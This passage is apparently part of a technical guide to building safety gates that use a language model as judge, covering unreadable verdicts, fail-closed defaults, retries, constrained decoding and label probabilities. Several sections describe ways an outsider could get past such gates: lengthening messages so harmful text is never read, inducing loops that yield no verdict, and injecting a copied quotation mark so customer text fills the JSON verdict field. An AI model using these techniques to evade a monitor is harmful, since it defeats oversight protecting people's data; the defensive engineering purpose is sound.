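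- The user who wrote *Gemini 3.0/2.5 API returns HTTP 200 with empty content* received empty answers after about 1,500 tokens of reasoning, marked as having stopped normally.

These are individual bug reports, so they don't show how common the faults are. A gate can handle all three by accepting an answer only if its stop reason is normal and its text contains the agreed verdict.

The parse-failure rate can also hide cut-offs. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) reports that 65% of the models' answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, ran into the token limit. The parser failed on only 5.4% to 12.4% of answers, depending on the model, so more than half of all answers must have been cut off but still contained a letter the parser could read. Some of those letters may have been options the model was still considering. A team should count cut-offs separately from parse failures.

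### A judge with 24% unreadable verdicts

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, studied how often a judge changes its verdict when it receives exactly the same input again. In a pilot, two judges compared pairs of responses to 80 prompts, in both orders and ten times per order, for 1,600 calls per judge. The judges could write freely within a limit of 4,096 tokens and were supposed to give their verdict as A, B or tie.

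About 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were unreadable, compared with about 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The verdict came at the end of each answer, and the unreadable answers hit the length limit before reaching it. The likely cause is a loop in which the model repeats the same passage until the software stops it. Ayyagari doesn't attribute the cut-offs to ordinary wordiness, because an explanation for this task normally takes a few hundred tokens.

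Ayyagari had also restricted Gemini's reasoning to 128 tokens, the lowest setting available, to save time and money, and thinks this caused the loops. A normal reasoning budget would probably remove them, but Ayyagari did not test one. The 24% figure therefore applies to this configuration and is weak evidence of how the model behaves in general use.

A gate that simply repeats a failed call would keep failing on some messages, because failures were not spread evenly across prompts in Ayyagari's tests. Ayyagari found no identifiable group of prompts behind the failures, but one prompt, with the responses in one particular order, failed in all ten runs. If every call had an independent 24% chance of failing, a prompt would fail all ten runs less than once in a million times. Most other prompts lost at most one of their ten verdicts.

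For the main study, Ayyagari enforced a fixed output structure that kept the explanation before the verdict, and at least 99.8% of verdicts were then valid for every judge and benchmark. The program also checked the parse-failure rate after each re-run and aborted if it exceeded 1% in the first re-run or 0.5% in a later one. With 500 prompts and ten models, a re-run has 5,000 verdicts, so these limits are 50 and 25 unreadable answers. The paper's first version gave the limit as 5%, which Ayyagari later corrected.

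A live gate can't abort this way because messages keep arriving, but it can alert someone at a similar threshold. At a rate of 24%, a strict email gate would hold back about 2,400 of every 10,000 messages without a verdict on any of them.

*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) also reports loops, along with malformed JSON and refusals that broke the format. One large Qwen3 model's output was almost always readable in most settings, but it was often unreadable when the model had to reason step by step in Greek. Some judges returned valid but empty JSON, which a check for valid JSON alone would miss.

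### When the judge reads only part of the message

Length limits also apply to the judge's input. If a program shortens a message to fit, an allow covers only the part that the judge read. Suppose the email gate sends the judge only the first 2,000 tokens of a 3,000-token draft, and a customer's home address is in the last paragraph. The judge can correctly answer SAFE, the parser can correctly read that answer, and the address still goes out. An outsider who can make the message longer can exploit this without persuading the judge of anything.

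The available space can be much smaller than the model's advertised maximum. The model in NVIDIA's *Content Safety with Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B* accepts up to 128,000 tokens, but the tutorial starts its server with a limit of 4,096 for input and output combined. If the developer reserves 2,048 tokens for the reasoning and verdict, the policy, the user's message and the reply must fit in the remaining 2,048. The server software normally rejects a longer request with an error, which makes the problem visible. Shortening the text automatically to avoid the error is dangerous because it hides the problem.

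Which part the program removes also matters. The grading program in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) shortens the problem statement first, then the response, and finally the reference solution. This delays cuts to the response, but the judge may then assess it against an incomplete problem statement. A recheck of one group of requests found none that exceeded the server's limit.

The text is sometimes cut off before it reaches the judge. Ayyagari capped the responses being compared at 2,048 tokens. By a conservative count, this cut off about 13% of the responses on one benchmark, and Ayyagari warns that it may have affected the comparisons between judges. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, the judge typically gave cut-off answers a 0 or 1 instead of the 2 that counted as correct. A safety judge may instead approve a cut-off response because the harmful part is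 missing.

The program should count the tokens before each call, including those in the template. In NVIDIA's example reply, a one-sentence user question comes to 408 input tokens, so nearly all of them must come from the template. When a message is too long, the developer has three main options.

The program can split the message into overlapping parts, have the judge read each one, and allow the message only if every part gets an allow. This covers the whole text but adds false denials. If the judge wrongly denies 1% of harmless parts, and the errors are independent, a harmless message in ten parts has a 9.6% chance of being denied (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The chance of an unreadable answer also grows with the number of parts. Splitting can also hide harm that depends on details in different parts, for example when one part gives a patient's name and another gives a diagnosis pages later. The overlap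 helps only when the details are close together.

The program can deny any message over a fixed maximum length. This rule is easy to enforce and test, and a sender who knows the limit can shorten the message. In the email example, the assistant could drop the quoted conversation and resubmit the draft. The program must then send exactly the shortened draft that the judge approved, not the original. The limit hurts people with good reasons to write at length, and an outsider could deliberately trigger denials by sending very long emails that the replies quote.

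**Passing it to a person** suits rare, important messages. The reviewer needs the complete text and a note that the judge has not read all of it, since a SAFE verdict based on only part of the message would invite a quick approval. This option stops working when long messages are common, because people who approve nearly everything soon stop reading closely, as Anthropic saw with Claude Code's permission requests.

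## Treating an unreadable answer as a denial

When the judge gives no readable verdict, the program must still either send the email or hold it. Long before anyone used language models as judges, security engineers had a rule for such cases, which was to refuse an action unless something explicitly permits it.

### Fail-safe defaults

Treating an unreadable answer as a denial follows the principle of "fail-safe defaults", under which a system denies access unless a condition grants it. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set this out in 1975 as one of eight principles for protecting information on shared computers, and credited E. Glaser with suggesting it ten years earlier.

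They argue that people notice a mistaken refusal sooner than a mistaken grant of access. If a developer lists everyone who may open a file and forgets someone, that person complains and the developer corrects the list. If the developer instead lists everyone who may not open it, anyone forgotten gets access, and nobody complains. The same goes for the email gate. A parser that doesn't recognise "Safe." holds back a harmless email, and an employee will soon ask where it went, but one that doesn't recognise "Unsafe." sends out someone's home address, and the company may never find out.

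MITRE's standard catalogue of software weaknesses lists the opposite design as *CWE-636*. The entry, which refers to Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, describes a product that falls back after an error to a less secure state than others available. The usual motive, according to the entry, is to "fail functional", meaning to keep the product running and save on administration and support. In December 2025, MITRE linked the entry to the category for mishandled errors in the OWASP Top Ten, a widely used list of web application security risks.

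MITRE's example is a network switch, which normally passes each message only to the machine it is addressed to. An attacker can overflow the table the switch uses to look up these machines, and some switches then send all traffic to every machine, including the attacker's. Breaking the access control thus has the same effect as defeating it. When a language model is the judge, the equivalent attack is a text that keeps the model from giving a verdict.

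### The default in code

These two functions handle the email gate's decision. Both return True for "send".

```python
def send_unless_denied(draft):
    allowed = True
    try:
        if ask_judge(draft) == "UNSAFE":
            allowed = False
    except Exception:
        log("The judge is unavailable")
    return allowed

def hold_unless_allowed(draft):
    allowed = False
    try:
        if ask_judge(draft) == "SAFE":
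            allowed = True
    except Exception:
        log("The judge is unavailable")
    return allowed
```

The first function starts from True and switches to False if the answer is UNSAFE. The second starts from False and switches to True if the answer is SAFE.

| What the judge returns | `send_unless_denied` | `hold_unless_allowed` |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | send | send |
| UNSAFE | hold | hold |
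| Safe. | send | hold (wrong) |
| Unsafe. | send (wrong) | hold |
| empty text | send without a verdict | hold |
| "Service overloaded" | send without a verdict | hold |
| no answer, connection lost | send without a verdict | hold |

The first function catches the failure and logs it, but then returns True. This error path is also easy to miss when repairing the function. If a colleague changes the comparison so that anything other than SAFE sets `allowed` to False, the function holds the email after every unrecognized answer but still sends it when the connection drops, because `allowed` is still True at that point.

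The second function never sends an email without an explicit approval, but it can't tell an objection from a breakdown. If the provider replaces the model and the new one writes "Safe." every time, the gate holds every email and its records look as if every draft contained personal data. A third outcome fixes that:

```python
from collections import Counter

VERDICTS = {"safe": "allow", "unsafe": "deny"}
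counts = Counter()

def gate(draft):
    try:
        answer = ask_judge(draft)
        outcome = VERDICTS.get(answer.strip().lower(), "unreadable")
    except Exception:
        outcome = "unreadable"
    counts[outcome] += 1
    return outcome == "allow"
```

The last line still allows only an explicit approval, so the email is blocked whether the result is "deny" or "unreadable". The counter lets the people who run the gate tell the two apart. A rise in denials may mean that the drafts have got worse, while a rise in unreadable answers points to a technical fault or an attack. The `except` branch also catches programming mistakes, which is normally bad practice because it hides them, but here a typo in `ask_judge` shows up as 100% unreadable. Developers should also log the cause, since a timeout and an unknown word need different fixes.

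### What a careless caller gets

Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library reports both the denial and the parsing failure behind it. According to *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the wrapper sets the field `valid` to False when it finds no verdict and adds a marker called `parse_failure`. It also returns the model's full output, so a developer can check what went wrong. A program that reads only `valid` still denies the text, and reading the marker as well lets the developer count these failures.

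The NeMo Guardrails helper that looks for a harm field also denies when parsing fails. It returns "harmful", and NVIDIA documents no separate signal for the failure. Suppose 1% of 10,000 messages are harmful and another 2% produce unreadable answers. The helper then returns "harmful" for 300 messages, 200 of which are parsing failures. If a model update renamed the field, the helper would return "harmful" for every message, and the team might spend a morning looking for an attack.

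Other products let the operator choose. Google's Model Armor screens prompts and responses, and Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API* has a setting for what happens when Model Armor can't process a request. "Open" lets the request proceed unchanged, and "closed", the default, rejects it.

The guardrail library from the software security company Mend has the opposite default. If a check fails to run, the library doesn't count this as a violation. The request continues, and the result contains a flag called `execution_failed`. To fail closed, a developer must either inspect that flag or switch on a strict option that raises an error.

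A fail-mode setting may also have no effect. Cisco's *Fail modes* documents a fail-mode field for each connector in the company's guardrail software, but warns that the scripts enforcing the checks never read it. The field still appears in the configuration editor, with "closed" as its old default, but operators have to change a different one, `guardrail.hook_fail_mode`. Someone who checks only the connector's field could see "closed" while the gate fails open. The surest way to find out what a gate does when the judge fails is to make the judge fail on purpose.

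### zeph-sanitizer line by line

The source code of `zeph-sanitizer`, a library for the agent program Zeph, shows how one gate can fail closed in one place and leave the matter undecided in another. The library asks a guard model whether a text tries to manipulate the agent. The model has to answer SAFE, or UNSAFE followed by a colon and a reason. In version 0.20.2, the code goes through these steps:

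1. If the text is blank, it returns Safe without asking the model.
2. If the text exceeds the maximum length, it cuts off the end and notes this only in the debug log.
3. If the call fails or takes too long, it returns Error.
4. If the answer begins with SAFE, and nothing or a whitespace character follows, it returns Safe.
5. If the answer begins with "UNSAFE:", it returns Flagged with the model's reason.
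6. For any other answer, it writes a warning to the log and returns Flagged, with the raw answer as the reason.

Step 6 denies by default. It rejects an empty answer, "safe" in lowercase and "I cannot determine safety", which is one of the library's own test cases. According to the comment above this step, a manipulated model may answer in the wrong format, so such an answer is itself suspicious.

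Step 4 is looser than the comments at the top of the file, which require exactly "SAFE". The code also accepts "SAFE" followed by a space or line break and more text, and a test confirms this is intended. So an answer of "SAFE" with "Correction: UNSAFE" on the next line counts as safe. The default in step 6 doesn't apply, because the parser has already recognised the answer.

Failed calls take a separate path. The result has a function called `should_block()`, which returns True only for Flagged texts, and only if the operator has chosen to block them. The obvious way to use it is:

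```rust
if verdict.should_block() {
    reject(message);
} else {
    forward(message);
}
```

After a timeout, the verdict is Error, `should_block()` returns False, and this program forwards the message. It does so even if the operator has set the fail strategy to "closed", because `should_block()` doesn't look at that setting. The calling program has to ask a second function:

```rust
let blocked = match &verdict {
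    GuardrailVerdict::Error { .. } => filter.error_should_block(),
    other => other.should_block(),
};
```

The library's comments include this instruction, and a test checks that `should_block()` returns False for errors, so the behavior is deliberate. It is still easy to misuse. Every program that uses the library needs the second call, and if a developer leaves it out, the program works normally until the guard model is slow. A single function that returned the final decision would remove the problem.

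Some of the comments also don't match the code. The parser turns unrecognised answers into Flagged whatever the fail strategy is, but the introduction to the file leaves them to that strategy, and the comment on Error lists "unparseable response" as a cause. If an operator chooses "open" to avoid disruption, the gate will still block when the guard model's answer is oddly worded. An operator watching the error counter will see zero while the guard model produces nonsense, because the code counts those cases as flagged.

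The library also has a warn mode, which lets flagged texts through. Texts for which the model's answer is unreadable count as flagged, so they go through too. This is reasonable for a trial period, as long as nobody mistakes it for protection.

### How Claude Code's auto mode reads a verdict

Auto mode in Claude Code launched on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). It is now the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*), so how it handles unreadable answers affects many users. According to Anthropic's engineering post, the first stage is prompted to lean towards blocking, but the post doesn't cover an answer that is neither "yes" nor "no".

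*Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, a post by the outside blogger finisky based on a reading of the client code, reports that an unreadable answer in the first stage sends the action to the second stage, where another unreadable answer blocks it. It reports that failed calls and timeouts also block the action. This is one person's interpretation of one version of the program, and it differs in a detail from the official description. Anthropic calls the first stage a single-token filter, whereas finisky reports a limit of 64 tokens, with the yes or no between a pair of tags.

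If finisky is right, an unreadable answer in the first stage only leads to a second-stage call. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of answers are unreadable in each stage. By Anthropic's figures, the first stage flags 8.5% of harmless actions, so about a tenth of harmless actions would reach the second stage, either because they were flagged or because the first answer was unreadable. The system would then deny 2% of those, or 0.2% of all harmless actions, because the second-stage answer was unreadable.

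According to Anthropic, Claude Code returns each denial to the agent with an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three denials in a row, or 20 in one session, the program stops the agent and prompts the user. If there is no user interface, it ends the process instead.

These limits also help when the judge breaks down. If each answer had an independent 2% chance of leading to a denial, three denials in a row would occur in fewer than one in 2,500 tasks of 50 calls. A streak of three is therefore a good sign that the agent's behaviour or the service has changed. However, finisky notes that an unstable service would keep returning users to manual approval.

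### What denial by default costs over a whole task

A 2% parse-failure rate sounds tolerable for a gate that checks one email at a time. An agent may need dozens of approvals to finish one task. If each call has an independent chance u of ending in an unreadable answer, the chance that a task with k calls meets at least one such denial is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − u)^k

| Unreadable answers | 10 calls | 50 calls | 200 calls |
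|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

For at most 1% of 50-call tasks to be affected, no more than about one call in 5,000 can get an unreadable answer. The effect on users depends on how the program handles a denial. An agent that can try another route loses a few seconds, but a program that aborts at the first denial would fail on almost two thirds of these tasks if 2% of answers were unreadable.

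Real failures tend to cluster on particular texts, as they did in Ayyagari's pilot, so fewer tasks run into a denial than the table suggests. But an affected task gets the same denial repeatedly.

### Asking the judge again

The cheapest way to reduce these denials is to repeat a call that produced no verdict. It also gives the judge another chance to approve something it shouldn't. Take a text that deserves a deny, and let each attempt have probability p of a false allow and u of an unreadable answer. The program repeats the call only after an unreadable answer and makes at most n attempts. The first attempt adds p to the total, the second adds u × p because it happens only if the first was unreadable, and so on:

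P(false allow) = p + up + u²p + … + uⁿ⁻¹p = p(1 − uⁿ) / (1 − u)

With p = 1%, u = 20% and n = 3, the result is 1.24%. The chance that all three attempts are unreadable is u³, or 0.8%. The table compares this policy with others at the same p and u.

| Policy | False allows |
|---|---|
| One attempt, deny if unreadable | 1.00% |
| Up to three attempts, then deny | 1.24% |
| Up to three attempts, then allow | 2.04% |
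| Up to three attempts, repeating after denials too | 2.97% |
| One attempt, allow if unreadable | 21.00% |

Retrying is worthwhile here. For a harmless text with the same u, it cuts denials for lack of a verdict from 20% to 0.8%. For a harmful text, it raises the false-allow chance by about 0.24 percentage points. Even with unlimited attempts, that chance would only rise to p / (1 − u), or 1.25%, which is the judge's error rate on readable answers. The average number of calls rises from 1 to 1.24, the same factor as the increase in false allows.

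In the 50-call task, a single retry lowers the share of unreadable answers from 2% to 0.04%, and the share of tasks with at least one denial caused by an unreadable answer falls from 64% to 2%. These figures assume that attempts fail independently. A judge that runs without randomness will often return the same unreadable answer on the retry, and a text that sends the model into a loop may do so on every attempt.

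The row with 2.97% shows a mistake that is easy to make, for instance by wrapping the whole gate in a general retry function that treats every "no" as a failure. The program then keeps asking until it gets an approval or runs out of attempts. Only an unreadable answer should trigger another call.

An attacker may be able to raise u deliberately. If a text makes 90% of the answers unreadable and p stays at 1%, three attempts give a false-allow chance of 2.71%. This chance can't exceed n × p, so a low limit on attempts keeps it small. The limit doesn't protect against an attacker who submits the text again as a new message.

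Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides* makes up to three attempts when the provider is overloaded or has an internal fault. It doesn't retry after a bad request, a rejected login or a call to a model that no longer exists, because the same call would fail again.

### What another model makes of the leftovers

A team that dislikes these denials might ask a second model what the unreadable answers meant. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, did this on a large scale in September. They gave 68 models C or C++ functions and asked whether each function contained a security flaw. The first line of each answer had to be "Verdict: vulnerable" or "Verdict: not vulnerable". Three other models then read every answer and reported its conclusion.

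The parser found no verdict line in about 5,200 answers, roughly 1% of the total. A second model read 44% to 57% of these as "vulnerable" and 43% to 55% as "not vulnerable", depending on the judge. If "vulnerable" means deny, a gate would contradict the second model's reading about half the time, whether it denied all unreadable answers or allowed them all.

The researchers paired each flawed function with its repaired version, so half of the functions in the test were vulnerable. A model that guessed would therefore also produce an even split. In live traffic, where harmful texts are rare, most unreadable answers probably concern harmless ones. The published failure rates also imply that four of the 68 models account for about 70% of the unreadable answers in the test. One of them, VulnLLM-R-7B, often wrote a clear verdict in the format from its training, "Correct Answer: vulnerable", but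 the parser did not recognize it.

The second models' handling of answers that contained nothing is more worrying. Their instructions asked for true or false, with no third choice, and they left only 0.2% to 0.3% of the 5,200 cases undecided. In a related test, the judge grok-4.3 classified 86 out of 86 empty outputs as "not vulnerable". A gate with that fallback would have allowed all 86 without a verdict.

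When an answer contained a verdict line, two of the judges agreed with that line in 99.9% of cases for the typical model. They became unreliable when the line was missing, which is when a gate would have needed them. If a team uses a second model anyway, it should give that model a "no verdict" option and not send it empty answers.

Repairing the format often achieves more. Ministral-3-8B put its verdict in bold, so the parser found no verdict for 14.1% of the functions. When Cichoń and Dmitruk allowed for the formatting, the share fell to 0.5%. Adding the bold version to a gate's list of accepted answers has the same effect and requires no guessing about what the judge meant.

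### When holding back does more harm

A false denial isn't always the cheaper mistake. Suppose a hospital uses the email gate for urgent test results. If the judge breaks down for an hour, a patient may miss a result that calls for treatment the same day, while most of the held emails contain nothing wrong. Let q be the share of unreadable cases in which the text really deserved a deny, H the harm of sending such a text and D the harm of holding back a good one. Failing open does less harm on average if:

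q × H < (1 − q) × D

If q is 1%, sending a bad email has to be more than 99 times as harmful as holding a good one for denial by default to reduce expected harm. Leaking a phone number probably isn't 99 times as harmful as missing a diagnosis. If q is 50%, as in the vulnerability test, denial by default reduces expected harm whenever a false allow is more harmful than a false denial.

The weak point is q. A team can estimate it from ordinary breakdowns, but an attacker who learns that unreadable answers are treated as allows will produce them on purpose, and nearly all of those should be denied. The inequality therefore supports failing open only where outsiders can't influence the judged text or gain nothing from a wrong allow. The hospital's own result letters might meet that condition, but emails that quote strangers don't.

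Failing closed can be abused too. An outsider who exhausts the company's quota with the model provider makes every call fail, so the gate stops everyone's email. MITRE recommends dividing resources so that a failure in one part doesn't bring down the rest. For a gate, this could mean a separate quota for urgent messages and a limit on how many calls one sender can cause.

If there are few unreadable cases, passing them to a person avoids the choice between two bad defaults. At 10,000 emails a day and a 2% parse-failure rate, reviewers receive 200 drafts, which take almost seven hours to read at two minutes each. During an outage they would receive all 10,000, which would take more than 300 hours. The queue therefore needs a rule for drafts that nobody reviews in time, and for most drafts that rule will again be to hold them. The hospital could have its staff read urgent results first and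 telephone the patient if the email has to wait.

Claude Code also falls back on a person when the judge is unavailable. According to Anthropic's documentation, if auto mode is selected but unavailable, the session starts in manual mode and the user approves actions.

Fixed rules can reduce how much depends on the judge. In Temporal's example, the judge classifies a message as "safe", "review" or "block", and ordinary code then searches the message for email addresses, phone numbers and banned words. A match changes the result to "block", whatever the judge's verdict. In the sample run, the judge passes a friendly product review that includes an email address, and the rule blocks it. The rules can only make a decision stricter, so a mistake in a rule may cause a false denial but never a false allow. The program keeps the judge's original verdict and reasoning next to the override so that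 a reviewer can see where they differed.

Whether fixed rules run before or after the judge matters when the judge fails. Temporal's example applies its rules after the judge has answered, so if all three attempts fail, the program never reaches them. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, the user's rules for denying an action or asking first apply before the judge sees it, so they keep working during an outage. A hospital that decides to fail open for urgent results could use the same order, with a rule that stops any email containing a second patient's record number. That rule would still apply when the judge was unavailable.

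## Constrained output and token probabilities

Denying unreadable answers blocks fewer legitimate requests when the judge produces few of them, so developers often restrict the format of the answer. They can ask for JSON in the prompt, or use software that stops the judge from writing anything outside a given format. They can also compare the probabilities the judge assigns to the two labels instead of reading a written answer.

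| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for JSON | a prompt that describes the object | text that is usually valid JSON | missing, renamed or repeated fields, unknown values, cut-offs |
| Constrained decoding | the prompt and a formal description of the format | text that fits the format, if the judge finishes | cut-offs, optional fields, forced choices |
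| Label probabilities | the prompt and the start of the answer | one number per label | wrong position, wrong form of the label, little probability on either label |

### Asking for JSON

For the email gate, the prompt could ask for an object with a reason and a verdict:

```
{"reason": "It gives a home address.", "verdict": "UNSAFE"}
```

A JSON library splits this text into named fields, so a "safe" in the reason no longer matters. The parser still needs a rule for objects that differ from the requested one. Here are a lenient and a strict version:

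```python
import json

def lenient(answer):
    data = json.loads(answer)
    return "deny" if data.get("verdict", "SAFE") == "UNSAFE" else "allow"

def unique(pairs):
    fields = dict(pairs)
    if len(fields) != len(pairs):
        raise ValueError("repeated field")
    return fields

def strict(answer):
    try:
        data = json.loads(answer, object_pairs_hook=unique)
    except (TypeError, ValueError):
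        return "unreadable"
    if not isinstance(data, dict) or set(data) != {"reason", "verdict"}:
        return "unreadable"
    if data["verdict"] == "SAFE":
        return "allow"
    return "deny" if data["verdict"] == "UNSAFE" else "unreadable"
```

In every answer below, the reason mentions a home address, so the gate should hold the email.

| Judge's answer | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
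| `{"reason": "…", "verdict": "UNSAFE"}` | deny | deny |
| `{"reason": "…"}` | allow (wrong) | unreadable |
| `{"reason": "…", "Verdict": "UNSAFE"}` | allow (wrong) | unreadable |
| `{"reason": "…", "verdict": "unsafe"}` | allow (wrong) | unreadable |
| `{"reason": "…", "verdict": null}` | allow (wrong) | unreadable |
| `{"reason": "…", "verdict": "UNSAFE", "verdict": "SAFE"}` | allow (wrong) | unreadable |
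| `{"reason": "…", "verdict": "UNS` | crash | unreadable |

The lenient function defaults to SAFE when the field is missing, perhaps because a developer wanted to prevent crashes. Python's JSON library silently keeps the last value of a repeated field, so the strict function has to check for repeats itself.

A permissive default can also be in code far from the parser. Developers often define the object as a class and use a library to check each answer against it. If the class contains a line such as `unsafe = False`, the library typically treats the field as optional and fills in False when the judge omits it. The answer then passes the check with a verdict that the judge didn't give. A verdict field should therefore have no default value.

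Most current models can write valid JSON, but tests on harmless texts overstate how reliably they do it. Biskupski and Kleber ran such a test and kept only the 30 models that returned valid JSON in at least 90% of their answers. When these models later judged transcripts of jailbreak attempts, using a long prompt with worked examples, those with up to 32 billion parameters commonly got the format right in only 74% to 85% of answers. The proprietary models did not have this problem. Some judges, particularly Llama 3.3 70B, occasionally refused to assess harmful material. Three others answered "somewhat_similar" where the prompt offered only "similar" and "not_similar".

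### Near-perfect JSON in 486,620 calls

A strong judge can follow the format almost every time. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to grade ten models' answers to 48,662 cybersecurity questions. The prompt asked for a JSON object with the answer the judge had found, the verdict CORRECT or INCORRECT, and a one-sentence justification.

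| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Valid JSON, 414,520 multiple-choice answers | 100.00% |
| Valid JSON, 72,100 open-ended answers | 99.99% |
| Correct decisions in a random sample of 80 | 80 |
| Correct decisions in 120 hard cases | 113 |

Every verdict that the program could parse was one of the two permitted words. People then checked whether the decisions were correct. The researchers drew the hard cases from answers where the judge had found no final answer or where its verdict differed from the result of a simple search pattern. The judge was right in 94.2% of these cases (95% interval 88.4% to 97.1%). All seven of its errors were in valid JSON, and in some of them it gave credit for an answer that the model had never settled on.

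Two of the seven errors came from the instructions, which asked for a letter where the answer should have been true or false. The researchers corrected this before calculating the scores. The prompt also let the judge enter NONE when it found no answer to grade, which it did 1,733 times. A second judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed in 94.6% of these cases. Cichoń and Dmitruk's judges had no such option, and one of them returned a verdict even on empty outputs.

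These conditions were favourable because the test used one capable model with no randomness in its settings, and nobody had written the texts to disrupt it. A prompt alone can get near-perfect JSON from a good judge under such conditions, but a gate that reads strangers' messages may do worse.

### Enforcing the format

Constrained decoding enforces the format while the judge writes. The developer supplies a schema or a grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid answers. For every token, the following happens:

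1. The judge computes a probability for each possible next token.
2. The software works out which tokens could continue a valid answer.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. It picks a token from these and moves on to the next.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the third and fourth steps as a formula. If P is the judge's own probability for a token and Z is the total probability of all permitted tokens, then:

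P(token, constrained) = P(token) ÷ Z for a permitted token, and 0 for any other

The object above fixes the braces and field names, allows any text inside the reason, and limits the verdict to one of two words. The judge can't add an introduction, rename a field or output a third label.

Constrained output is guaranteed to match the schema only if the judge finishes its answer. If the judge reaches its token limit partway through the reason, the object is incomplete and the parser has to reject it. The reason needs a maximum length, because otherwise the judge can repeat itself until it reaches the limit. Despite this limitation, enforcing a schema usually makes far more answers readable. Ayyagari, who lost 24% of one judge's verdicts to cut-offs in a pilot, recommends schema enforcement for all future tests of judges.

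Even with an enforced schema, an outsider's words can fill the verdict field. In JSON, a quotation mark ends a piece of text unless a backslash precedes it. If the judge copies a quotation mark from a customer's message without adding the backslash, the reason ends there, and the copied text that follows can supply the verdict. Without enforcement, the judge might then add its own verdict, and the strict parser would detect the repeated field. An enforced schema permits only one verdict, so the object ends after the copied one and looks normal. Removing the reason field avoids this, and the judge can still reason in a separate block that the parser never reads.

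### How a forced choice hides an unreadable answer

Suppose a schema permits only the words SAFE and UNSAFE. For one email, the judge gives SAFE a probability of 0.012 and UNSAFE 0.008. The other 0.98 goes to openings such as "I", "The" or a line break. The software divides both permitted probabilities by their total, 0.02, so SAFE ends up with 60%.

The next table shows what happens to 10,000 harmful emails that all produce these numbers. For the free answer, it assumes that the judge stops after writing a label.

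| How the gate reads the judge | Allowed | Denied by verdict | Denied as unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer that must equal SAFE | 120 | 80 | 9,800 |
| Forced choice, picked at random by probability | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Forced choice, always the more probable label | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Forced choice, valid only if the labels hold at least 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

The gate goes from stopping nearly all of these emails to letting most or all of them through, while the parse-failure rate falls from 98% to zero, which appears to be an improvement. This is a reading error, because the approval does not reflect a judgment that the email should be allowed. The error cannot be detected from the resulting text.

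The probability missing from the permitted labels can go to other answers. In Biskupski and Kleber's study, judges sometimes returned "somewhat_similar" or refused to answer. An enforced schema would have turned each of these responses into one of the two permitted labels. A third label such as UNCLEAR provides an option for uncertain cases, provided that the prompt explains it and the gate treats it as a denial.

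Nguyen and colleagues prove that constrained decoding can't make a correct answer less likely if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the format permits that answer. The example is consistent with this, since the probability of UNSAFE, the correct verdict, rises from 0.8% to 40%. But SAFE also becomes 50 times more likely. In the proof, an unreadable answer counts as wrong, which suits a benchmark. A gate, however, denies the text when the answer is unreadable, and denial is the right outcome for every harmful text. Constrained decoding can therefore improve accuracy and still lead to many more false allows.

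Labels of several tokens add another distortion, because the software considers only one step at a time. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, describe this as myopic. As an invented example, take the labels NO RISK and HIGH RISK, and a judge that wants to write "NO, it gives an address":

| | NO RISK | HIGH RISK |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first word | 0.30 | 0.20 |
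| Probability that RISK follows | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Probability of the whole label | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Share when comparing whole labels | 14% | 86% |
| Share under constrained decoding | 60% | 40% |

At the first word, the software compares only the probabilities of NO and HIGH, and NO is more probable. After picking NO, the judge can only continue with RISK. Single-token labels don't have this problem.

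The remedy for all these cases is to check the total probability of the permitted tokens before the software removes the others. In the example with SAFE and UNSAFE, that total is 0.02, so the gate should treat the answer as unreadable. For longer answers, the program can multiply the values of Z from each step. This gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for NO RISK and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for HIGH RISK.

With JSON, checking the token probability in the verdict field alone isn't enough. A judge that would refuse if unconstrained may assign a probability of only 0.03 to the opening brace. Once the software forces it to write the brace and the field names, it may assign 0.99 to one of the labels, because a label is the natural continuation of a half-written object. A low value at the brace can also have a harmless cause, such as a judge that tends to begin with a code fence, so developers should look at some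 of these cases before they set a threshold.

The program needs the probabilities from before step 3, because afterwards the probabilities of the permitted tokens always add up to one and the check would always pass. If a service doesn't return the original values, the developer can send the judge a sample of the same texts without the constraint and count the unreadable answers.

### Reading label probabilities directly

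The program can also read the judge's probabilities without letting it write a verdict. It sends the usual prompt followed by the start of an answer, such as "Verdict:", and looks up the probabilities of both labels as the next token. This leaves no answer text to parse, and none in which the judge could quote a customer. The developer can make the gate stricter by changing a number:

```python
def read_probabilities(p_safe, p_unsafe):
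    if p_safe + p_unsafe < 0.95:
        return "unreadable"
    return "allow" if p_safe >= 0.9 else "deny"
```

A program that only compares the labels' probabilities makes the same mistake as the forced choice, because 0.012 is greater than 0.008. Requiring SAFE to have at least 0.9 of the total probability prevents this even without the first check, whose purpose is to distinguish a format problem from a denial. Neither threshold measures how likely the verdict is to be right. If an outsider has manipulated the judge into approving a message, the judge may assign SAFE a probability of 0.999.

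For many models, "safe" with a space in front of it is a different token from "safe" without one, and "Safe" is a third. If the program looks up the wrong variant, it finds a probability close to zero. Some hosted services return probabilities for only the few most probable tokens, or return none at all.

Reading probabilities can also give quite different results from reading text, even with the same model and questions. Berriche and colleagues compared both methods on multiple-choice tests:

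| Model and test | Accuracy from written answers | Accuracy from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
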